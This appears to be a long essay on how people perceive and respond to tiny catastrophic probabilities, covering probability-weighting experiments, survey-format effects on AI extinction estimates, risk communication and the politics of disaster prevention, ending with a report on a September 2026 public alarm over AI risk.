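Probability weighting can account for the first row. If someone would pay $18 to avoid a 99% chance, weights of 95% for the 99% chance and 4% for the 1% chance imply that they would pay about 76 cents to avoid the 1% chance, which is close to the actual $1. The same calculation for the shock gives 42 cents, but people offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it.

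"Probability neglect" is Sunstein's term for reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. He tested it by asking 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, average payments rose by 173% among students given a plain description of the cancer and by 81% among those given a gruesome one, but the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, repeated the test at Harvard and found a sharper contrast. The average rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description, and from $212 to $250 with the gruesome one. They also asked students how much money they would want for accepting a shock after class, which some might really receive. The median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had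 a 1% chance.

The Harvard groups had between 12 and 23 students each, and larger or more realistic tests have given the theory less support. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated another experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's article, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. In the original, with 40 participants, 70% chose the kiss when each prize had a 1% chance, and 35% chose it when each was certain. With 7,218 participants, the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. That replication didn't involve shocks, but *A shocking experiment* used real ones and found probability weighting similar to what earlier studies had found for money. It is therefore doubtful that fear routinely makes people ignore probability when they choose.

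People's fear may not reflect a risk's probability even when their choices do. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited for a shock, and their bodily arousal depended on its stated strength but not its stated probability. In another study, the odds affected how much people would pay for risky investments but barely affected how worried they said they were. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue more generally that emotional reactions to a risk often differ from people's reasoned judgement of it. A minister might therefore calculate correctly that a risk had fallen from 1% to 0.01% and find voters just as worried as before.

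Acting on a worry can create new dangers. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy gas in Virginia. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the extra driving almost certainly increased those residents' overall risk of death.

### Tiny numbers that look alike

People respond too weakly to differences between small probabilities even when they aren't very frightened, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence about fear. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how much they would pay for insurance, showing each person only one probability. Sunstein reports that the average amount was about the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. It also hardly changed between 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000.

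Perhaps people misjudge small probabilities because they have nothing to compare them with. Most educated people know that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in 1 million, but few could say whether either is a lot. Comparison helps only partly. In a British study of serious road injuries, people would pay just 20% more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, when three times the benefit should be worth about three times the money. A bare statistic was not enough for participants in a study by Kunreuther and his colleagues, but a good deal of detail about more familiar risks on the same scale did help.

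Reacting the same way to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million is a serious handicap in thinking about AI risk. In Charles Jones's model, a tenfold change in the probability determined whether to spend heavily or not at all. Someone with this handicap can't feel that difference, so they have to rely on the arithmetic.

Some economists now think much of probability weighting arises because the arithmetic is hard. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants how sure they were that their answers were the best ones for them. The less sure people were, the less their answers varied with the probability. They propose that a person who doesn't know how much a 1% chance is worth starts from a middling value and adjusts too little, which inflates small chances and shrinks large ones.

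In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea asked people to value a set of boxes containing different sums of money. In one version, they would receive the contents of a single box drawn at random. In the other, they would receive the average of all the boxes for certain, so the only difficulty was calculating it. People made similar errors in both versions, which suggests that attitudes to risk were not the cause. In a 2025 comment, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues object that many participants had misunderstood the instructions, and that the pattern in the riskless version largely disappears among those who had understood them.

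If the difficulty explanation is even partly right, clearer presentation should make people respond more to differences in the odds, as the detailed comparisons did for Kunreuther and his colleagues' participants. But the explanation doesn't account for the zero bids. If people start from a middling value and adjust too little, they should overpay for insurance against a 1% risk rather than bid nothing.

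### Learning from uneventful years

One reason people neglect unlikely risks is that they often learn about them from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave one group written descriptions of the possible outcomes of gambles and their probabilities. A second group saw only two buttons. Pressing a button drew a sample outcome from one of the gambles, and people could press as often as they liked before making a choice that counted. The first group chose as if they overweighted the rare outcomes, as prospect theory predicts, while the second chose as if they underweighted them.

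Much of the gap comes from small samples. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Psychologists still argue over how much of the gap would remain if everyone's sample matched the true odds.

Two people can therefore react in opposite ways to the same danger because one has read about it and the other has worked near it. This could plausibly happen with AI. A programmer may have used a model thousands of times without seeing anything worse than a bug, while a minister has read a briefing about engineered epidemics. Hertwig's experiment didn't test anything like this. The programmer's experience is real evidence about ordinary failures, but it is almost no evidence about catastrophes that would happen only once.

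Warnings add a further kind of experience. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, imagine officials who order people off a barrier island whenever there is a 5% chance of a disastrous hurricane. They consider this prudent, but worry that residents will come to regard the officials as crying wolf. On average, 19 of every 20 evacuations would be unnecessary. (Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that people would evacuate ten times before a disastrous hurricane hit, but a 5% chance implies about twenty.)

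A sensible policy produces more false alarms when the event is rarer and worse. A government following the cost-loss rule would be right to order the $1 billion pause each time the probability of catastrophe reached 0.1%, even though about 999 in 1,000 pauses would have had no catastrophe to prevent.

Studies of weather warnings suggest that false alarms do some damage, though less than officials often fear. After two hurricanes threatened South Carolina in 1996 and came ashore elsewhere, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents and found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether they left the second time. However, in a 2009 study of American tornado records, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The study was observational, so other differences between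 the areas might explain part of the result.

In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. People followed the advice they were given less often when it had produced more false alarms, but the effect was modest, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. A mild night doesn't prove a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing wrong, and participants made better decisions when they received the probability of freezing along with the advice.

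None of these studies involved anything like 999 false alarms in a row. Residents can also see whether a tornado arrived, but after a pause in AI development with no catastrophe, nobody could easily tell a false alarm from successful prevention. This is another case of the preparedness paradox.

### Known odds and disputed odds

An experimenter can tell that someone overweights a 1% chance because the experimenter set the chance at 1%. A person who would pay $4 to avoid a possible loss of $100 might believe the chance is 4% and weigh it correctly, or believe it is 1% and give it four times the weight it deserves. These explanations are easy to tell apart in the laboratory, but not in the case of AI catastrophe. Someone who demands drastic precautions may have a high estimate of the risk, may be giving their estimate heavy weight, or both. Someone who dismisses the risk may have examined the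 arguments and found them weak, or may have rounded a small probability down to zero without examining anything.

Uncertainty about the odds also changes behaviour. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, some exact and some ambiguous. With both kinds of probability, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more. If this carries over to AI, disagreement among experts would tend to make the public more cautious. This caution isn't necessarily a mistake, given the case for a margin of safety.

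The sums in these experiments are also tiny compared with the losses from an AI catastrophe, and people were protecting their own money. Laboratory measures predict even ordinary insurance choices imperfectly. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, measured how 1,730 people weighed probabilities and losses, then gave them 12 insurance choices, and found some correlation between the measures and the choices. It would be rash to use a γ of 0.69, estimated from 25 students, to correct a nation's attitude to extinction risk.

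The gambles show that two people can agree completely on the odds and still disagree about whether to act, so better forecasts alone would not settle the argument over AI.

Sometimes the probability people respond to isn't a genuine estimate. Sandman recounts how a 2016 report by the Global Priorities Project, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, claimed that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The claim rested on a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, taken from a British government review of climate economics that had used the figure only as a modelling assumption. The group later published a correction. Because the figure was not a sound estimate, a reader who shrugged at the original claim was not neglecting a real probability, though it might have looked that way.

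## How wording changes the judged risk of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest between AI experts and superforecasters. It also put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates from the general public. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

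The Institute then asked the same group again, but first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, people answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

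The second survey gave people no new information about AI, but a government relying on it would make a different decision about the hypothetical $1 billion pause. If a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, the expected loss is $20 billion, so the pause is well worth its cost. The expected loss falls to about $33,000 if the chance is 1 in 30 million, too little to justify the pause.

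### The odds or the examples

The second survey changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the list of examples. To separate their effects, the Institute would have needed four versions of the question, and it ran two:

| | No examples of rare events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer as a percentage** | 2% | not tested |
| **Answer as "1 in X"** | not tested | 1 in 30 million |

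The examples clearly had some effect. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described a further test in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). When the Institute cut the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, so their answers depended on where the list ended. Karger wasn't sure whether they had no idea how small the probability was or were using the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely".

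The format probably had an effect too. Most percentages people see are between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks AI extinction is barely possible may write 1% or 2% without meaning one chance in a hundred or one in fifty. People are more used to seeing odds of "1 in X" in lotteries, where X is often in the millions. A reader commenting on the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one, although they are equal. People who all mean "possible but extremely unlikely" could therefore give very different numbers.

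*1-in-X bias* reports five experiments on health risks, with 975 adults, in which people judged a risk to be higher when it was written as "1 in X" than as the same ratio with larger numbers (for example, 1 in 200 is the same as 5 in 1,000). People who were good with numbers were no less prone to this. The effect also appears with good outcomes. Pighin and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which more people wanted a lottery ticket when the chance of winning was given as "1 in 27" than as "3.7%". If 1 in 1,000 already looks alarming, a person who wants to express a negligible risk has to pick a much larger X.

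But these experiments tested how people read a probability they were given, while people in the tournament had to produce their own, so the experiments can't show how much of the 600,000-fold drop came from the format. The findings may not even apply to extinction. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) concludes from ten experiments that "1 in X" makes a risk seem more likely mainly because it makes examples easier to bring to mind, and there are no past examples of human extinction to recall.

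Another reader of the Institute's announcement suggested an inexpensive experiment that would largely settle the matter. One group would see the probabilities of the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other would see the odds of everyday events, such as a die landing on 5.

Neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million can yet be called the public's belief. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and made one up to suit the question. Officials do this too. Karger recalls that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards lower risk, and she gave a figure of about 15%, five times the AI experts' median.

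### Whether experts would move too

Experts may be less sensitive to the wording. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. This is plausible, but a reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. A thousandfold drop would be far smaller than the public's, yet it would lower the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the Institute had not yet shown the examples to either group.

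The tournament's medians may also be skewed by who took part. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. Karger notes that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join, which would have lowered the experts' median. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

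*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when AI experts and superforecasters debated, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. But the result looks different depending on whether one compares their forecasts by difference or by ratio. Before the debate, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, so one could say that the debate halved the disagreement. However, the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The difference in points is more useful for estimating how much harm a policy would prevent, while the ratio shows how differently the two groups see the world.

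The two groups' track records do not help much in choosing between them either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute's later check of 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, found the groups about equally accurate overall. Those questions covered only the first few years after the tournament, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of skill at judging the risk of extinction by 2100.

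Researchers can test ways of asking about low probabilities by using rare events whose frequency is known. Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After he told her the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the organisers' plan for later research, lists finding better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts as one of five priorities. Karger said some methods had been more accurate than others in an experiment with a few hundred people, but he didn't know whether the result would hold up. The Institute does not seem to have published the final results.

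Success with bee stings would not guarantee success with AI, because bee stings happen every year and researchers can count the deaths. Karger hopes to work up to harder cases, for instance by asking how likely lightning is to kill someone 50 years from now.

### When the question itself changes

Rewording a question sometimes changes its meaning, so people can give different answers without making a mistake. In a later project, the Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and some sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the Institute asked about the next 1,000 years and widened the question to include AI killing at least half of humanity, the concerned group answered 40% and the sceptics 30%. A journalist could honestly report that the groups strongly disagreed or that they almost agreed,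 depending on which question the report used. Much of their dispute was about when the danger would arrive, which affects how urgently governments need to act.

Adding a condition to the question can also change the answer. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard using the question that had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. They added an instruction to assume that companies developing AI would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". With this instruction, p(doom) no longer depends on a guess about government action, but the instruction also rules out some of the things that might prevent a catastrophe. The audience's median before the event was 50%. The added condition may explain some of the difference from the researchers' 5%, but so may the makeup of the audience, who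 had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "Under 5%", and counted every answer in that range as 2.5%. They would have counted someone who believed the risk was 1 in 30 million at 750,000 times that person's real estimate. This simplification is reasonable for an audience like theirs, where more than half put the risk at 40% or higher, but the survey's ranges were too coarse to reveal the tiny probabilities that appeared in the tournament's second survey.

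The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, an author of both the book and the survey, a 35-minute conversation in which his co-author Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Afterwards, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer twice. The median rose so much because the survey used wide ranges, so a few people raising their answers was enough to move the middle response from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

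Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them. Confidence also increased, mostly among people who knew little beforehand. Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as people updating their beliefs, which may be right, but there was no comparison group. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. An equally good talk by a sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates and left them just as confident.

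### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

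Hoes and Gilardi found no evidence that headlines warning of an AI catastrophe made readers less worried about present harms. The headlines increased fear of a catastrophe, but people were still much more worried about biased decisions and job losses. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

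This is good evidence against the claim that individuals have a fixed supply of worry. The distraction argument, however, is largely about institutions, which have limited time, staff and money. A survey participant can worry about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software. But a parliamentary committee with time for six hearings can't add one on extinction without dropping another, and a regulator with ten AI specialists has to decide what they work on. Editors and research funders face the same kind of choice.

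Institutional attention also doesn't simply follow public worry. When the public gives an issue little priority, officials and organised interests have more say over it, so a few people who find extinction risk compelling could shift an agency's agenda while opinion polls stayed the same. Warnings might also draw more attention to AI as a whole, which would bring more staff and money to work on present harms too. To find out whether these effects occur, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and staff assignments before and after prominent warnings.

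### Which messages make people want to act

In the headline experiments, participants could say they were worried about everything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 1,063 Americans to choose between messages, to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The study used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

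Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The paper argues that campaigners should build support through everyday concerns, and it presents the test as validating that strategy. Two of its authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. That doesn't make the data wrong, and the authors take extinction risk seriously, so they had little reason to make it look silly. But they had a case to make, and the test measures less than the paper suggests.

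A forced choice only ranks the six themes; it doesn't show whether any of them would persuade people to act. Participants didn't have to sign anything, and people in the study's own focus groups rarely connected their fears about jobs with political action, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single bad one could pull down the average. This happened to mental health, which averaged around zero without one very low-scoring line about an AI therapist.

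Weapons of mass destruction, which are among the AI catastrophes that governments worry about most, came third in the test. This suggests that people don't reject messages simply because they are about catastrophe, and that a familiar kind of catastrophe may be easier to campaign on than loss of control. The paper's explanation is that reminders of death make people defensive, that people misunderstand exponential growth, and that extinction by AI has no connection to their personal experience. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

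Research on messages that try to persuade by frightening people counts against the first explanation, at least as a general rule. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, in a meta-analysis. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, but were still somewhat persuasive without such advice. The researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired.

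Much of that research concerned health, where frightened people can often protect themselves by getting a vaccination or a test. Someone frightened by AI can at most press a government or company to act, and has little reason to think one letter will make a difference. An extinction warning that names a bill and explains how to support it should therefore work better than one that only describes the threat. This is an extrapolation, and Trippenbach and colleagues' test didn't compare warnings with and without a course of action.

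If AI catastrophe feels remote, another approach is to make it personal. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a different future. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and the system uses the answers to write an opening and work out a plot. It then suggests continuations as they write. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day.

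In both experiments, the personalised stories made the issue feel closer than an expert's ready-made story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their effects on policy views differed much more. They raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the ready-made story, but did not clearly raise it compared with writing about an unrelated subject. They raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the ready-made story, enough to move an average participant to about the 70th percentile of the comparison group.

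Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected the satellite stories to change more minds because the subject is less politically divisive. The second experiment also used different and more detailed questions about policy, which might explain some of the gap. Neither experiment dealt with AI risk, so we can only guess which result a story about an AI catastrophe would resemble. Stories about a divisive subject would probably produce results closer to those for science funding.

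The satellite story changed people's views by describing what an attack would be like for them. A story like this could win support for defences whether an attack was likely or nearly impossible, so it would be as useful for provoking overreaction as for countering complacency.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the gravest risks. But a law written to protect children from chatbots may do nothing about engineered viruses. Their test shows which themes people find most compelling, but not whether the resulting public pressure would lead to rules that reduce the dangers the campaigners fear most.

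### Formats that make numbers easier to judge

Several formats help people understand a stated risk without pushing them towards a conclusion. The simplest is to give every risk the same denominator. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, where the larger number is the smaller risk. It also recommends expected frequencies, such as "4 in every 1,000", for chances below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. The tournament's four medians are much easier to compare this way:

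| Who answered, and how | As stated | Out of 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, percentage | 3% | 900,000 |
| Public, percentage | 2% | 600,000 |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 0.38% | 114,000 |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 |

Researchers disagree about how the denominator affects people's judgment of a risk. The same guide reports that a risk with a small numerator seems less serious than an equal risk with a large one, so 1 in 20 should seem safer than 5 in 100, but the experiments on "1 in X" found the opposite. One of Savadori and Pighin's experiments suggests that 1 may be a special case, perhaps because it makes people picture one particular person. Giving all the risks the same denominator avoids the problem, since any distortion should then affect them all in much the same way.

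*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* found that the extra alarm caused by "1 in X" disappeared when people saw an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones marked. A verbal analogy made no difference. For the superforecasters' 0.38%, a grid of 1,000 figures would have about four marked. Showing 1 in 30 million would take a grid of 30 million figures, so icon arrays don't help with the smallest estimates.

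Other harmless-looking details can lower the risk people perceive. *From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009) confirmed that people think themselves less likely to be harmed when a threat faces a larger group, even if they are told the probability. Its scenarios were health threats and lotteries. If the same is true of extinction, which threatens everyone, the size of the group might make people feel safer than the odds justify.

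Breaking a risk into its causes can have a similar effect. Suppose a report lists five non-overlapping routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. The total is 5%, but readers who see the five small numbers may judge a catastrophe less likely than readers who see only the total. Writers who list the routes should therefore print the total as well. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments on this effect and found that a small group of people giving extremely low answers accounted for much of it.

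Comparisons with familiar risks need more care. Detailed comparisons helped participants in Howard Kunreuther's insurance experiments tell small probabilities apart, but some people in the tournament picked their answers from the list of examples. A communicator explaining a number can choose comparisons on either side of it, but a researcher asking what people think has no number to start from, and any list may influence the answer. Varying the list between groups would at least show how much influence it has.

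Numerical ranges are useful when experts disagree, and they seem to do little damage to credibility. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, about figures such as unemployment. Adding a range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, while saying only that the true number might be higher or lower reduced it more. Ranges for AI risk are far wider than those for unemployment, so they might reduce trust more.

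Karger suggests testing a decision against both the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. The hypothetical $1 billion pause passes with both estimates, while a measure with a threshold of 1% would pass only with the experts'.

Catastrophic headlines and a persuasive speaker can raise concern about AI extinction. The best evidence on winning support favours familiar harms and personal stories, but only stories have been shown to change policy views, and those policies weren't about AI. Icon arrays and giving risks the same denominator help people understand an estimate, but they can't correct a bad one. The most promising way to improve estimates is to test different ways of asking for them, using rare events with known frequencies. Anyone who surveys people about AI catastrophe should ask some of them for a percentage and others for odds. If the two formats produce answers that support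 different policies, the survey is too weak a basis for choosing between those policies.

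## How alarm becomes policy, or fails to

For a warning about a rare catastrophe to change policy, officials have to notice it among many others and believe it. Somebody then has to propose a measure, and the people who could adopt it have to expect more credit than blame for doing so. The warning can fail at any of these steps. Political scientists know most about credit and blame, because they can study them through election records.

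### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between places could not distort the result. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. At that rate, the party gained one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, gained it no votes that they could detect.

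Preparedness was nonetheless a good use of money. Disaster damage averaged $47 billion per four-year election cycle, and preparedness spending over the previous two cycles averaged $670 million. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending, or $6.7 million, reduced damage by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each extra dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. The savings continue in later cycles but shrink as flood walls age, and the total after discounting is about $15 per extra dollar.

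Other researchers often repeat the $15 figure, but it is quite uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.105% gives a range of about $1.60 to $13 for a single cycle. The $15 is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that if officials fund the most urgent projects first, the next project will save less than the ones before it. Even $1.60 is a good return on a dollar, but between 1985 and 2010, 3% of federal disaster spending went to preparedness and 97% to relief, according to WashU (2021), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis.

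One possible reason is the preparedness paradox, in which voters can see a relief cheque but not the flood damage that a levee prevented. Another is that the benefits may arrive after the president responsible has left office. This delay can't be the whole explanation, because projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either.

A later study, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), challenges the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said prevention should have priority and 20% said relief should. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Referendum results give this finding some support. Voters passed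 9 of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness held since 1990 (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. But one more defeat would have lowered the 82% to 73%, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster.

Both studies could be right. In the survey, everyone learned what the governor had spent, whereas few voters in a real election know how much their president spent on levees. People may therefore want prevention but fail to reward it, and politicians may mistake that failure for indifference. Legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, according to The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

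Better information might not be enough. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that their politicians spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates. Voters in the model don't know politicians' motives. Until a flood comes, for example, a voter can't easily tell an honest official's budget for flood walls from one that enriches the official's friends. Gilens and colleagues class this with theories in which voters suspect that officials will waste or steal prevention money, but people in the survey did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to favour relief.

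If the model is right, it should apply even more strongly to AI. Engineers can inspect a levee, and the next flood will test it. Voters would have much more trouble finding out whether an expensive programme to prevent loss of control had achieved anything.

### Neglect and sudden attention

Officials also have limited attention. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, show that from 1947 to 2003 most US federal programmes' budgets changed little in most years, while a few changed enormously. They reason that if policymakers had weighed many signs of trouble together each year, the yearly changes would have formed a bell curve instead, as sums of many separate influences usually do.

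Jones and Baumgartner argue that governments are "continually underadjusting and then overcorrecting" because policymakers focus on one indicator and neglect the rest. They simulated this with five artificial indicators of a problem and measured the kurtosis of the results, which is higher when extreme values are more prominent. When all five indicators had equal weight, the kurtosis was 2.94, close to the 3 of a bell curve. When one had 80% of the weight and the others had 5% each, it rose to 5.65. In practice, errors build up in the areas officials neglect until they can no longer ignore them. For example, officials had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse became public.

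Political institutions can make jumps in policy larger. Opponents can block a measure while pressure for it is weak, but once the pressure is strong enough, some may join the campaign and demand even more.

A big jump in policy isn't necessarily an overreaction, since it may correct years of neglect. The bell-curve argument also assumes that no single influence dwarfs the others, but a war can. A government that tripled its military budget after an invasion would be acting sensibly.

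Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that politicians sometimes choose to do too much or too little. They may overreact to please voters or to look more extreme than their rivals. To avoid blame, they may also underreact, which can later lead them to overreact on purpose. Maor adds that disproportionate policies sometimes work. For instance, a central bank that promises unlimited support during a panic may never have to provide much of it.

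A companion article, *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, includes perceived costs and benefits as well as real ones in its definition of overreaction. This definition helps predict whether a policy will survive the next election, but it is less useful for judging whether the policy was worth having, since a frightened public may perceive benefits that don't exist.

### Whether experts worry more than the public

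After a plane crash or a terrorist attack, the public often worries more than the experts do. Wiener claims that the reverse is true of rare catastrophes, because people have no vivid experience of them. If so, pressure to prevent such events would have to come mainly from specialists, who are a small share of voters.

Evidence is mixed on whether experts worry more about AI than the public does, because the answer depends on which experts are asked and how the public is asked. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the public's median estimate for extinction fell between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' when people answered in percentages, but far below both when they answered with odds.

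Worried experts may give advice that nobody acts on. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models people whose activities add to a shared harm, and who receive advice about the damage from an expert whose claims they can't check. The expert wants what is best for everyone, which probably creates a motive to exaggerate, because each person bears only part of the damage they cause and so does too little to reduce it. When there are many contributors or the damage is small, people ignore the expert and act on what they already believed.

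Neither condition describes AI catastrophe very well, since only a few companies build the most advanced systems and the possible damage is immense. But the problem of unverifiable advice does apply, because a researcher can sincerely estimate a 10% chance of extinction and nobody else can check the number.

### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The post had over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and later passed 150 million.

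Replies from Coxon's former colleagues made the news bigger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that he found such responses more shocking than the resignation.

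Other alarming figures circulated at the same time, but they were not all estimates of the same outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean much less than extinction. All of these people were more worried than the typical AI researcher. The median estimate in the survey Kauk analysed was 5%.

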